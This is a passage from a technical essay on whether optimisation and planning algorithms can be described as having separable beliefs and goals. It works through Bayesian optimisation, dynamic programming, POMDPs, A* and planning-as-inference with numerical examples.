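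Together these ideas suggest testing a description by independent variation. The judge changes only the supposed belief, then only the supposed goal, and checks each time whether behaviour changes as the description predicts. Neither Dai nor the essay on goal-directedness proposes this test, which combines ideas from both. It is not an established criterion, though psychologists run similar experiments on animals.

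For a robot that calculates its expected times, sensor readings change the belief, and changing a number in the objective changes the goal. Suppose the hospital decides to count noise in the right corridor as 2 extra minutes. The right corridor now counts as 8 minutes instead of 6, while the left corridor still takes 4, 7 or 10 minutes on average at the three probabilities in the table.

| Goal | Blockage probability 0.2 | Blockage probability 0.5 | Blockage probability 0.8 |
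|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest time | Left | Right | Right |
| Shortest time, with noise counted | Left | Left | Right |

The judge can write down the bottom row before anyone changes the objective. A robot that only follows the rule "right if *n* is at least 1" will keep to the top row, as it did when the right corridor grew longer, until an engineer rewrites the rule.

A belief-and-goal description is less informative for the alternating device. No input changes its supposed belief that repeating a digit is unsafe, and no part of it stores a goal that someone could replace without changing that belief. If someone rewires it to output 0, 0, 1, 1, the old description doesn't help predict the result, and they have to invent a new belief to fit.

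McGregor and colleagues' theorem still applies to the calculating robot, even if the change of objective is counted as another input. An observer can always say that the robot believes it must behave as it does in each of the six cases. But this observer has to know all six turns before writing the description, whereas someone using the ordinary belief-goal description can work them out from three probabilities and two objectives. The judge should therefore require the prediction before changing the objective.

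Independent variation cannot always show exactly where belief ends and goal begins. The robot with the odd weights would turn the same way as the ordinary one after every reading and for every length of corridor, because the ratio between its two totals would always match the ordinary robot's. Telling them apart would require looking at the numbers each one stores.

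## Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation is the easiest of these algorithms to describe in terms of beliefs and goals, because its code contains a probability distribution over what is unknown and a formula that scores each possible trial. A single trial can take twenty hours, as in the car-crash simulation that Jones, Schonlau and Welch mention in *Efficient Global Optimization of Expensive Black-Box Functions* (1998). The system here is one run of the program, from first trial to last.

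### From one trial to the next

Suppose a laboratory wants to find the temperature at which a reaction yields the most of a drug. The program starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the curves that might relate temperature to yield. The prior is often a Gaussian process, meaning that the yields at any finite set of temperatures have a joint normal (bell-shaped) distribution. Here, the expected yield at every temperature is 0.9 grams, with a standard deviation of 0.5 grams. The prior also includes a kernel, which determines how strongly the yields at two temperatures are correlated. In this case the correlation is 0.92 for temperatures 5 degrees apart, 0.72 at 10 degrees apart, and almost zero at 50.

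After each trial, the program updates the prior on the results so far, which gives the posterior. If measurements are exact, the posterior mean *m* and standard deviation *s* at a temperature *x* are

*m*(*x*) = μ + *c*ᵀ*K*⁻¹(*y* − μ)

*s*²(*x*) = σ² − *c*ᵀ*K*⁻¹*c*

where μ and σ² are the prior mean and variance, *y* lists the results, *K* contains the covariances among the temperatures already tried, and *c* lists the covariances between those temperatures and *x*.

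Suppose trials at 60 and 65 degrees produced 0.87 and 1.0 grams. For 70 degrees, the first formula gives 0.9 − 0.85 × (0.87 − 0.9) + 1.70 × (1.0 − 0.9), or about 1.1 grams, so the model predicts that the yield will keep rising a little. The standard deviation there is about 0.1. At 120 degrees, far from both trials, the posterior still matches the prior, with a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

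An acquisition rule then scores the untried temperatures. The program tests the one with the highest score, adds the result to its data and repeats. When the budget runs out, it recommends either the best temperature it has tried or the one that is best according to the posterior, as *Information-theoretic Bayesian Optimization* (2025) describes.

The posterior functions as a belief. Jones and colleagues point out that the value at an untried point is unknown rather than random. The distribution therefore represents information about the reaction, and this information determines the next trial.

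The goal is the utility on which the acquisition rule is based. *Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs* (2025) defines a typical acquisition score as the average of a utility over the results that the posterior predicts. According to *Sampling from Gaussian Processes* (2025), this utility may reward a better result, knowledge of where the optimum lies, or knowledge of how high it is, depending on the rule. Garnett (2022), in *Bayesian Optimization*, treats the subject as a branch of decision theory and includes a chapter on utility functions. Two programs can therefore have the same objective, the highest possible yield, but different goals when choosing each trial.

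### Expected improvement

Expected improvement is the most widely used rule, according to *FigBO* (2025). It scores each candidate by its average improvement over the best value so far, *b*. A result *Y* counts as an improvement of *Y* − *b* if it is higher than *b*, and as zero otherwise.

To derive the formula, write the unknown result as *Y* = *m* + *sU*, where *U* has a standard normal distribution, and let *z* = (*m* − *b*)/*s*. The result beats *b* when *U* is greater than −*z*, so

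EI = ∫ (*m* − *b* + *su*) φ(*u*) d*u*, taken from *u* = −*z* to infinity,

where φ is the standard normal density. The first part of the integral is (*m* − *b*) times the probability that *U* exceeds −*z*. That probability is Φ(*z*), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For the second part, the derivative of φ(*u*) is −*u*φ(*u*), so the integral of *u*φ(*u*) from −*z* upwards is φ(*z*). Therefore

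EI = (*m* − *b*)Φ(*z*) + *s*φ(*z*)

Suppose the next trial has to be at 70 degrees (candidate A) or 120 degrees (candidate B), and the best yield so far is 1.0. For A, *m* is 1.1 and *s* is 0.1, so *z* is 1 and the score is 0.1 × 0.841 + 0.1 × 0.242, or about 0.108. For B, *m* is 0.9 and *s* is 0.5, so *z* is −0.2 and the score is −0.1 × 0.421 + 0.5 × 0.391, or about 0.153. The program chooses B, although B's expected yield is lower. Any result below 1.0 has a utility of zero, however low it is, so a wider range of possible results raises a candidate's score.

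### Varying the belief and the goal

This program suits the test of independent variation because someone can change either the posterior or the acquisition rule without changing the other. Suppose the laboratory changes the belief by running an extra trial at 115 degrees, which yields exactly 0.9 grams. The mean at 120 degrees stays at 0.9, but the standard deviation falls to about 0.2. B's score falls to about 0.040, so the program chooses A.

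If there were no extra trial, but the laboratory had promised its next batch to a customer, the goal would change because only that batch's yield would matter. The score would then be the mean, 1.1 for A and 0.9 for B, and the program would choose A again.

A judge can combine these changes and add others. For example, an engineer who expects hot reactions to do better might set the prior mean to 1.2 at 120 degrees. The goal could also be to maximise the probability of any improvement, however small. This probability is Φ(*z*), which is 84% for A.

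| Goal | B has mean 0.9, s.d. 0.5 | B has mean 0.9, s.d. 0.2 | B has mean 1.2, s.d. 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest expected improvement | B | A | B |
| Highest probability of improvement | A | A | A |
| Highest yield from the next trial | A | A | B |

Each goal gives a different row, and the judge can work out all nine entries before running the program. The description passes a test that the alternating device in the previous section failed.

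Jones and colleagues illustrate how the goal affects the search by minimising a one-variable function, starting from five trials. A program that always tests where the predicted value is lowest keeps returning to a local optimum near 2.8 and misses a better one elsewhere. A program that maximises expected improvement also tests 2.8 first, but then tests 8.8, in a region with few trials.

The upper confidence bound, a common rule, doesn't separate belief from goal so neatly. It scores a candidate by *m* + β*s*, where β is a weight the engineer chooses. In the laboratory example, the program chooses B if β is above 0.5 and A if it is below. No utility that depends only on the next result can produce this score. When *s* is 0, the result is certain to be *m* and the score is *m*, so the utility of any result would have to equal the result itself. The average utility would then always be *m*,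 with nothing added for uncertainty. An observer could say that the program is optimistic, because it scores each candidate as if the result will be above the mean, or that it values learning about uncertain candidates. Both descriptions predict the same choices, and the effect of β is clear under either. *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* (2025) notes that a search with a weight of zero settles too early on a local optimum, while one with a large weight converges slowly.

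### A false belief

Suppose further trials around 65 degrees find nothing better than 1.0 grams, and 120 degrees would in fact produce 1.5. Jones and colleagues' program stops when the highest expected improvement is below 1% of the best value so far, or 0.01 grams here. With the prior above, the expected improvement at 120 degrees is 0.153 grams, so the program continues and finds the better yield. If an engineer had set the prior standard deviation to 0.1 instead of 0.5, the expected improvement at 120 degrees would be about 0.008 grams, and the program would stop.

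A belief-goal description explains this as a sensible choice based on the false belief that yields everywhere are close to 0.9. It also shows the engineer what to repair. Correcting the prior is enough to make the program continue, without changing the acquisition rule or the stopping threshold.

More data may not correct such a belief. The formula for *s*² contains the temperatures tried but not the yields, so with a fixed prior, a very surprising result leaves the program as confident as an expected one would. Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, warn that this makes the model's error ranges unreliable unless someone fits the kernel to the results. Jones and colleagues' program refits it after every trial. They also check the initial model by leaving out each result in turn and predicting it from the rest. On one test function,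 a result was about four standard errors from its prediction, and they allow only three. They fixed this by modelling the logarithm of the function.

Even so, their program stopped too early on two of four test functions. On one, it stopped after 34 evaluations with an error of 1.7%, when reaching the target of 1% would have taken 35. On the other, it stopped after 84 with an error of 1.9%, when reaching the target would have taken 121. Jones and colleagues give two reasons. The standard error is slightly too small because the formula treats the fitted kernel as if it were known for certain, which amounts to an overconfident belief. The score also counts the gain from only the next evaluation, rather than from all the remaining ones. This second fault is in how far ahead the program plans, so a perfect posterior would not remove it.

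### How far ahead the program plans

Expected improvement scores every trial as if it were the last. Suppose two trials remain and the best value so far is 1.0. One of four untried settings gives 1.5 and the other three give 0.5, but the program doesn't know which is which. Testing a fifth setting can't beat 1.0 but would reveal the good one. Each of the four has an expected improvement of 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, and the fifth setting has an expected improvement of zero, so a program that maximises expected improvement tests two of the four and finds the good one half the time. A program that planned both trials together would test the fifth setting first and then be certain to gain 0.5.

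Someone who assumes that a one-step program "wants the best result by the end of the budget" will sometimes predict the wrong next trial. Assuming that it "wants the best result after one more trial" gives the right prediction. So does assuming that it "wants the best result by the end, but believes that every trial is the last", although that belief is odd if the program also keeps a count of the trials left. The simplest test for a longer-term goal is to change the number of trials left. A one-step program makes the same next choice whether 2 trials remain or 30, so there is no reason to attribute a longer-term goal to it, even if its users have one.

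Engineers mostly accept this limit. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026) reports that one-step rules are typical because they work well enough and take little computation. According to *Efficient Nonmyopic Bayesian Optimization via One-Shot Multi-Step Trees* (2020), exact planning over the whole budget is generally intractable because it involves uncountably many possible data sets and settings, and possibly many steps. Planning with belief states is easier in some smaller problems, which dynamic programming can solve. As a compromise, *binoculars for Efficient, Nonmyopic Sequential Experimental Design* (2019) proposes working out the best batch of experiments to run together, running only one of them, and then starting again. This method plans more than one step ahead without planning how each result would change later choices.

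### Describing the same program as interpolation

A sceptic can describe the same calculation without probability. Kanagawa and colleagues show that the posterior mean is identical to the smoothest curve through the data, with roughness measured by a norm that the kernel defines. (This holds for a prior mean of zero, so in the laboratory example the smooth curve describes departures from 0.9.) If the measurements are noisy, the posterior mean instead equals the result of kernel ridge regression, a standard method that trades smoothness against fit, as long as its smoothing constant is set to match the noise. The posterior standard deviation is also the largest error that interpolation could make at that point if the true curve has a norm of 1. Kanagawa and colleagues conclude that one can define the "uncertainty" estimate without any probabilistic argument.

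On this account, the program fits a smooth curve, computes an error bound, and runs the next trial where a certain formula is highest. This mechanical description is correct and predicts every trial. The equivalence also shows that a Gaussian process in the code isn't enough to establish that a program has probabilistic beliefs.

However, the error bound does not explain the expected-improvement formula. The formula's Φ and φ terms come from averaging over a normal distribution, and a bound gives only a range of possible values. The sceptic can include the formula in the description as arithmetic, but has no reason to choose it over another.

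The sceptic's objection is stronger for the upper confidence bound. If the true curve has a norm of at most β, its value at *x* cannot exceed *m* + β*s*, so the program is simply testing the point with the highest upper limit. But that limit depends on past results and determines the next trial, so it is still information that the system has and uses. The objection therefore shows that the belief need not be a probability distribution, but not that the system has no belief. Relabelling the posterior as a curve with an error bound also leaves the table above unchanged, because the engineer can still change the data and the scoring formula separately. This does not settle whether anyone who has the code needs to speak of beliefs.

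### Beliefs that a designer wrote

Another objection is that the beliefs belong to the engineer, who chose the prior. This is largely true before the first trial, but the final posterior depends on results the engineer did not have when writing the program, and it may contradict what the engineer expected.

Fitting the kernel makes the program's beliefs depend more on the data and less on the engineer. Jones and colleagues' kernel has a parameter for each variable that measures how quickly the function changes with that variable, and the program estimates these parameters from the trials. In their comparison using 21 trials of a two-variable test function, the fitted model is visibly closer to the true surface than a thin-plate spline, a smooth surface whose building blocks are fixed in advance. The estimates can still be wrong. If the program wrongly estimates that a variable has no effect,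 its predictions and scores don't depend on that variable, so nothing directs it to explore the variable thoroughly.

Two programs with the same posterior and the same rule choose the same next trial, regardless of where their beliefs came from. A more useful question is which parts of the belief the program can revise. In the laboratory example, the program can revise its expected yield at 120 degrees after a trial at a nearby temperature, but if the kernel is fixed, only the engineer can correct a mistaken assumption about how fast yields change with temperature.

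### Optimisers that write their beliefs down

Some recent optimisers keep their beliefs in ordinary language. *Belief-Calibrated Optimization* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) studies how to improve AI agents that consist of a language model and a scaffold, the program that gives the model its instructions, tools and memory. A second language model, the proposer, repeatedly edits the scaffold to raise the share of tasks the agent passes. In the usual version, the proposer can read all the earlier scores and logs, but its conclusions are lost after each round.

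Chen and colleagues add a document in which the proposer records its beliefs about how edits affect results. Each entry contains a claim that evidence could refute, the conditions under which it applies, a confidence between 0 and 1, a status (hypothesis, confirmed or refuted), the evidence for and against, and roughly how many failures the claim explains. The document starts empty, and the proposer must not fill it with guesses. Before each test, the proposer predicts how its edit will affect particular tasks. Afterwards it compares the prediction with the outcome, revises the relevant entries, and chooses an edit that tests an uncertain belief or acts on a well-supported one. Chen and colleagues compare the document to the probability model in Bayesian optimisation, and the choice of edit to an acquisition rule.

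In one run on GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing and other tools, the proposer predicted that answering from a summary of the evidence would help on tasks with long histories. The edit fixed five tasks but broke four, because the summary replaced answers that were already correct. The proposer then limited the summary to cases where the agent had no usable answer. Five more tasks passed and none broke, which raised the pass rate from 0.450 to 0.575.

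The method beat an otherwise identical loop without the document on all five benchmarks. On tasks not used in the search, its advantage ranged from 0.022 on command-line tasks to 0.152 on GAIA. Each comparison used one run per method, so the small differences could be due to chance. In a separate check with three short runs per method, the average pass rate was 0.467 with the full method, 0.430 without a document and 0.427 with free-form notes. However, runs of the same method differed by up to 0.13.

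Chen and colleagues also tested whether the content of the document matters. They asked a fresh language model to forecast the effects of 40 past edits with no document, with a copy containing falsified conclusions, or with the real document. Of the improvements it forecast, 44% occurred with no document, 46% with the falsified copy and 54% with the real one. The edits came from only four runs, too few for a statistically significant result (p = 0.125).

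This experiment resembles changing the belief in a test of independent variation, but it measures another model's forecasts rather than the proposer's next edit. The proposer can also read the raw logs, so it might choose the same edit whatever the document contains. A more direct test would falsify one entry mid-run and check whether the next edit changes as expected from the false entry. It would then restore the entry, tell the proposer to minimise cost instead of failures, and check again. Chen and colleagues concede that the document is a language model's summary of evidence rather than a calibrated posterior, so a judge could predict the direction of such changes but, unlike with candidates A and B, could not compute them.

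The beliefs in the document also concern only one agent. Chen and colleagues tested the finished scaffold for AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated phone apps, after replacing the agent's language model with a wordier one. The scaffold repeated all its notes at every turn, so it often ran out of room for text. At the new model's highest effort setting, it passed 51.6% of the 372 tasks and returned nothing on 99, while the scaffold from the loop without a document passed 68.5%. The optimisation run had already ended, so the method could no longer revise the beliefs behind that design. Even during a run, it has no way to give less weight to old evidence after such a change.

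## Dynamic programming and A*

Bayesian optimisation starts with something unknown, such as the yield at 120 degrees, so it is obvious what its beliefs are about. A route-planning program has a goal that is easy to state, but it often starts with a complete map, so it is less clear what it could have beliefs about.

Dynamic programming and A* are two standard planning methods, and both can run on the same small map. A robot has to get from S to G through one-way corridors. The route through A takes 6 minutes (1 from S to A and 5 from A to G), and the route through B takes 4 (2 from S to B and 2 from B to G). The system here is one run of the planning program, not the robot that later follows the plan.

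### Bellman's equation

Dynamic programming, which the mathematician Richard Bellman set out in a 1957 book of that name, works backwards from the destination. Let V(*n*) be the lowest cost of getting from *n* to G, so that V(G) = 0. Every route from *n* begins with a corridor to some next place *n*′, at a cost of *c*(*n*, *n*′), and then continues from *n*′ to G. The cheapest continuation costs V(*n*′), so the cheapest route from *n* is the one with the lowest sum of the two costs:

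V(*n*) = min [*c*(*n*, *n*′) + V(*n*′)], taken over every *n*′ that a corridor from *n* leads to

This is Bellman's equation. On the map above, V(A) is 5 + 0 = 5 and V(B) is 2 + 0 = 2. V(S) is the smaller of 1 + 5 = 6 (through A) and 2 + 2 = 4 (through B), so the robot should go to B first, even though the corridor to A is shorter.

If a map contains loops, a program can't always work backwards in a single pass. It can instead start with arbitrary guesses and repeatedly replace each guess with the right-hand side of the equation. *Beliefs We Can Believe in* (Fickert, Gu and colleagues, 2020) cites the standard result that the guesses converge if the map is finite and every cost is positive. If all the guesses start at zero, the first round gives 5 for A, 2 for B and 1 for S, because it uses the old guesses for A and B. The second round corrects S to 4.

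### What a planner with a complete map could believe

The program gets no new information about the building between the two rounds, even though the change from 1 to 4 looks like learning. The map already implies that the cost from S is 4, and the program is only calculating it. None of the early guesses remain by the end of the run.

The final values combine facts about the corridors with the choice of destination. If the destination moves from G to A, V(S) falls from 4 to 1, although every corridor is as long as before. A value therefore can't serve as a belief that is separate from the goal.

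That leaves the map, which a judge can change without changing the destination. For example, if the judge changes the map to give the corridor from A to G as 2 minutes instead of 5, V(S) becomes 3 and the plan goes through A. Moving the destination to A while leaving the map alone also changes the plan, but for a different reason. Both results are predictable. A map can also be false, as the hospital robot's was after someone locked the courtyard door.

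Even the map separates belief from goal only if the programmer has stored them separately. A cost of 5 might mean that the corridor takes 5 minutes, or that it takes 2 minutes and the hospital counts its noise as 3 more. If the program stores only the total, a change in that number doesn't show whether the belief or the goal has changed.

When the map is complete, the only thing in a finished calculation that could count as a belief is the part of the map that describes the building. That part stays the same throughout the run, so a fixed rule such as "at S, go to B" can include it as easily as it includes an unchanging goal.

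### When part of the state is hidden

A belief can change during a run if the program has to infer the current state from observations, as in a POMDP. *Point-based approximations for fast POMDP solving* explains that plans for such problems are defined over states of information instead of states of the world, because the program cannot observe the state of the world directly.

In a standard example, which Sutton and Barto include in slides for their reinforcement learning textbook, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a large reward is behind the other. The program can open a door or, for a small penalty, listen for the tiger. Listening indicates the correct side with probability 0.85 and the wrong side otherwise.

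Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, an introduction for mathematicians, divides the belief update into two steps. The first predicts how the hidden state *z* will have changed after an action *a*:

predicted belief(*z*) = Σ T(*z* | *z*′, *a*) × old belief(*z*′), summed over all earlier states *z*′

Here T gives the probability of each next state. The second step applies Bayes' rule to the new observation, using the predicted belief as the prior.

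Listening doesn't move the tiger, so the first step changes nothing. Starting from 0.5, a sound on the left raises the probability that the tiger is on the left to

0.85 × 0.5 / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85

A second sound on the left raises the belief that the tiger is on the left to 0.7225 / (0.7225 + 0.0225), or about 0.97, while a sound on the right would return it to 0.5. In the repeated version of the game, opening a door starts a new round with the tiger in a random place. The prediction step then resets the belief to 0.5 without any new sound.

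Bellman's equation still applies, with beliefs instead of places on a map. Suppose that in a single game listening loses 1 point, the reward is worth 10 and meeting the tiger loses 100. If the tiger is on the left with probability *p*, opening the right-hand door is worth 10*p* − 100(1 − *p*) on average. That is −45 at the start, −6.5 after one sound on the left and 6.7 after two. The value of listening is −1 plus the average value of the two beliefs it could lead to. Solving the equation with these numbers gives a simple policy of listening until one side is three sounds ahead and then opening the other door. If meeting the tiger lost only 20 points, a lead of two sounds would be enough.

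This program passes the test of independent variation during a single run. Another sound changes its belief, a different penalty changes its goal, and each change has its own predictable effect on when the program opens a door.

The rest of the model stays fixed. Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman's *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* describes methods that need a complete model of the environment from the start. If the sounds were correct only 60% of the time, two on the left should raise the probability to just 0.69, but the program would still calculate 0.97, and further listening would not correct its assumed accuracy of 0.85. Levine notes that if the program is unsure how the world changes, the designer can treat the unknown quantities as additional hidden variables, and the same update will then learn them.

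A planner can also have false beliefs about what it will learn later. Sutton and Barto point out that QMDP, a shortcut that assumes all uncertainty will disappear after one step, can't produce policies that act to gain information. Suppose the tiger game also allowed the program to wait, at a penalty of 0.5. QMDP would value waiting at 9.5, since it assumes that the tiger's position will then be known, and listening at only 9, so it would wait for ever. An engineer can explain this in terms of belief and goal by saying that the program wants the reward but acts as if it will find out where the tiger is anyway, so it doesn't listen.

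### How A* uses an estimate

Dynamic programming computes a value for every place, including many that a robot will never visit. A* tries to examine fewer. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968), in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, introduced it for maps that a program explores by generating the neighbours of one place at a time, which they call expanding that place. A* gives each place *n* that it has reached a score:

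*f*(*n*) = *g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*)

The first term is the lowest cost of any route from the start to *n* found so far. The second, the heuristic, estimates the remaining cost from *n* to the goal. A* keeps a list of places that it has reached but not yet expanded. At each step, it takes the place with the lowest score from the list, always favouring the goal in a tie. If that place is the goal, the run ends. Otherwise, A* expands it and scores its neighbours.

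The table shows three runs from S to G on the map, with different estimates for A and B. The estimate for G is zero in all three.

| *h*(A) | *h*(B) | *f*(A) | *f*(B) | Places expanded | Cost returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | S, B | 4 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | S, A, B | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 8 | S, A | 6 |

In the first run, A* expands B and finds a route of cost 4 to G. Since A has a score of 5, A* stops without expanding A. In the second run, it expands A first and finds a route of cost 6, but B has a score of 2, so A* expands B as well and finds the better route. In the third run, it again finds the route through A first, but B has a score of 8, so A* returns the route of cost 6 without expanding B.

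Hart and his co-authors proved that A* always finds a lowest-cost route if *h* never exceeds the true remaining cost and every corridor costs at least some fixed positive amount. To see why, suppose A* is about to return a route that costs more than the minimum, *C*. Some place on a lowest-cost route is still on the list, and A* has already found the lowest cost of reaching it from the start. Adding *h*, which is at most the true remaining cost, gives that place a score of at most *C*. The goal's current score is higher than *C*, so A* would have to expand that place before stopping.

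They also proved that, apart from ties, no method with the same guarantee and no more information expands fewer places. If a method skips a place whose score is below *C*, its information doesn't rule out a very short route from there to the goal. On a map with such a route, the method would miss it and fail to meet the guarantee.

### Whether the third run had a false belief

Someone might explain the third run by saying "it overestimated the way through B." This can be read as a claim about belief, since Hart and his co-authors define *h*(*n*) as the lowest remaining cost that the available information allows. If the places are cities, for example, no road can be shorter than the straight line between its ends, so the straight-line distance to the goal is a suitable *h*. Setting *h* to zero amounts to assuming that any city might be arbitrarily close to the goal by road, as if roads could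 pass through "hyperspace".

On this account, *h*(B) = 1 is the true claim that the route from B to G costs at least 1. The second run's claim, that it costs at least 0, is also true but rules nothing out, so the program does more work. The third run's claim, that it costs at least 6, is false. The first theorem can therefore be stated in terms of belief: if all the bounds A* uses are true, it will find a cheapest route. False bounds do not always cause a mistake. If *h*(B) were 3.5, A* would expand A first, then B, and still return 4. The mistake begins when *h*(B) reaches 4, because B's score is then no longer below the 6 that A* has found through A.

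Hart and his co-authors also considered whether the estimates at different places should agree. In one of their examples, the estimate at the start rules out any route shorter than 8, but the estimate at a city 6 units further on is only 1. The second estimate leaves out information used in the first. The consistency assumption prevents this by requiring that, for any two places *m* and *n*, *h*(*m*) is no more than the cost of getting from *m* to *n* plus *h*(*n*). At first they thought that the proof about the number of places expanded needed this assumption. *Correction to "A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths"* thanks Ron Colman, a reader, for pointing out that it does not. The assumption is still useful in practice, because when it holds, A* never has to expand the same place twice.

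One objection to speaking of belief here is that *h* is fixed. In the run with *h*(B) = 3.5, A* expands B and finds the goal only 2 minutes away, but *h*(B) stays at 3.5, and the next run starts with the same error. A* revises only its record of routes during a run. In the second run, for instance, the shortest known time to G falls from 6 minutes to 4. However, a belief need not change under the definition used so far, which requires only that a system has the information and acts on it. The map in dynamic programming was also fixed. Because *h* is fixed, this belief cannot explain any learning, but it still explains the error, and an engineer can infer from it that any estimate below 4 would correct the error.

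A more serious difficulty is that a high *h* need not reflect a mistake about the map. Hart and his co-authors suggest using an estimate that is sometimes too high when a quick answer matters more than the shortest route. For cities on a grid, they propose adding the east–west and north–south distances to the goal, which usually gives the shortest route and often requires less work. An engineer who follows this advice knows that the estimate may be too high, so the high value reflects a willingness to accept longer routes, which is part of the goal.

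We cannot tell from the third run alone which explanation is right. Suppose the engineer uses the true bounds *h*(A) = 1 and *h*(B) = 2 but multiplies *h* by 3 in every score to finish sooner. The scores are then 1 + 3 = 4 for A and 2 + 6 = 8 for B, and A* again expands S and A and returns 6. In this version, called weighted A*, the bounds and the multiplier are separate numbers, so a judge can change one at a time. The original third run has only a single figure of 6 for B. "It overestimated the way through B" is a belief explanation if the engineer meant that figure as a bound, but it is misleading if the engineer was trading accuracy for speed.

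### Estimates that can be wrong by different amounts

Some programs revise *h* as they go. A robot that has to move before it can finish planning might look only at neighbouring places, add the time to reach each one to that place's *h*, and go to the one with the lowest total. It then stores that total as the new *h* for the place it is leaving. This applies Bellman's equation to one place at a time. If *h* starts at zero for A and B, the robot goes through A on its first trip and learns that A is 5 minutes from G. On its second trip it tries B, and from then on it always takes the best route.

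But if the robot starts with the estimates from the third run, it goes through A on every trip. Its estimate for A rises from 4 to 5, but the route through B still seems to cost 8, so it never goes to B and never finds out that its estimate of 6 is too high. An overestimate can keep the robot away from the place where it would discover the error, whereas underestimates lead it to places where it can correct them. The same problem occurs with learned values in reinforcement learning.

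A program would have a reason to check B if it recorded how uncertain each estimate was. In *Heuristic Search as Evidential Reasoning* (2013, first presented in 1989), Hansson and Mayer object that ordinary search takes its estimates at face value. They treat an estimate as a reading from an unreliable sensor. Their program, the Bayesian Problem Solver, has a table of how often each true distance occurs with each value of *h*. It also uses the constraint that neighbouring places must have similar distances to the goal. If one place is 17 feet from the goal, a place one foot away must be between 16 and 18 feet from it. If that second place has another neighbour, also one foot away, that is 19 feet from the goal, the second place must be 18 feet from it. Less certain evidence shifts the probabilities in the same way.

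Hansson and Mayer tested the Bayesian program on the Eight Puzzle, in which a player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three frame. They compared it with Minimin, which searches to a fixed depth, moves one step towards the position with the lowest estimate and then repeats. They measured how often a move led closer to the solution. The Bayesian program passed 70% after examining about 175 positions, while Minimin needed about 6 million. Even that comparison favours Minimin, because the tests at that depth used positions far from the solution, where a random move is right nearly 69% of the time. The Bayesian program also had an advantage, since its table came from the solutions to every possible puzzle. With a table based on a much smaller sample, it needed about 750 positions.

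In another experiment, Hansson and Mayer changed only Minimin's estimates. The usual estimate is exactly right close to the solution. They raised it to 4 at the 17 positions, out of 181,440, where it had been 3 or less. Minimin then soon stopped improving as it searched deeper, and eventually did little better than random moves. Its earlier success had depended largely on finding a few perfect estimates.

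In *Real-Time Planning as Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Mitchell, Ruml and colleagues (2019) use a distribution over costs to decide where to search next as well as where to move. Suppose the robot at S has to leave soon. The route through A is certain to take 6 minutes, while the route through B is equally likely to take 4 or 10. B takes 7 minutes on average, so A is the better choice for now. If B would take only 4, choosing A wastes 2 minutes, so the expected regret of choosing A is 0.5 × 2 = 1 minute. Only examining B more closely can reduce this regret. Their program, Nancy, expands whichever place it predicts will reduce the expected regret most, then moves in the direction with the lowest expected cost. The reasoning resembles expected improvement, which chose an uncertain temperature over one with a higher expected yield.

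On the 15-puzzle, a larger version of the Eight Puzzle, Nancy did badly when it could expand only 3 positions before each move. With 1,000 expansions, its solutions exceeded the optimal cost by 65% as much as those from a search that chose its expansions as A* does. The practical advantage may be smaller, because Mitchell and colleagues counted expansions rather than computing time, and Nancy's calculations with distributions take extra time.

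They also tried a method that assumes the true cost of every option will be known before the next decision. When only one more level of the problem was unknown, this assumption was correct and the method was optimal. It performed badly on longer problems, and they suggest this was probably because the assumption was too strong. QMDP made a similar mistake about future information in the tiger game.

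Nancy's first version assumed that the possible costs followed a normal distribution. Fickert and colleagues replaced this assumption with data. Their program first solves practice problems and records the estimate and the true cost for many positions. The true costs recorded for one value of *h* then form the belief for any new position with that value. This version did well on some kinds of problem where the original had done badly. A follow-up, *Real-time Planning as Data-driven Decision-making* (Fickert, Gu and colleagues, 2020), reports that Nancy generally beat earlier methods, particularly on harder problems. *Bounded-Cost Search Using Estimates of Uncertainty* (Fickert, Gu and Ruml, 2021) applies such beliefs to searches for any solution below a cost limit.

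These beliefs are unusual because nothing in a sliding puzzle is hidden or random. The program has the rules and the starting position, which determine the cost of every option, so it is uncertain only about the result of a calculation it has not had time to finish. Levine discusses a similar problem in mathematics called logical uncertainty, which concerns how to assign probabilities to statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Once a program with a complete map has finished its calculation, only the map could count as a belief. Until then, the program can also have beliefs about what the map implies, and in Nancy those beliefs determine what it examines next.

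### Planning as inference

In all of these programs, the costs specify the goal and the probabilities represent what is likely. Converting the costs into probabilities as well turns planning into an inference problem.

Suppose that each corridor of cost *c* gives the robot an imaginary "good" signal with probability e⁻ᶜ, independently of the others. Both routes are equally likely at first. The program then asks which route the robot is on, given that every signal was good. The probabilities along a route multiply, so their exponents add up to the total cost. That gives e⁻⁶ for the route through A and e⁻⁴ for the route through B. By Bayes' rule,

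P(B | all signals good) = 0.5 × e⁻⁴ / (0.5 × e⁻⁴ + 0.5 × e⁻⁶) = 1 / (1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.88

A program that picks the most probable route will choose B, the same route that Bellman's equation gives. But 0.88 is not the probability that B is the shorter route, which is certain from the map. If the engineer measured time in half-minutes, the totals would be 8 and 12, and the same calculation would give 0.98. The figure depends on the weight given to each unit of time as well as on the building.

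A program could also choose its route at random with these probabilities. It would go through A 12% of the time and take 4.24 minutes on average, which is worse than always going through B. But it would be optimal if the goal were to minimise the average time minus the entropy of the choice, where entropy measures how unpredictable the choice is. Physicists call this kind of difference a free energy, a term also used in the free energy principle, a theory of how living things act.

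In Levine's general version, a goal can be a probability distribution *g* over observations, which assigns higher probability to observations the agent prefers. The logarithm of *g* then acts as the utility. Levine gives the example of a creature whose distribution is concentrated on a body temperature of 37°C, so it finds cold surprising and puts on a coat.

This doesn't necessarily mean that there is no real difference between beliefs and goals. Levine also notes that any bounded utility over observations can take this form, so the translation can't show that a particular planner lacks a goal. It does make it harder to tell goals from beliefs by watching behaviour. If a robot takes B on 88% of its trips, an observer could attribute to it equal starting probabilities and costs of 6 and 4, or equal costs and a starting probability of 0.88 for B.

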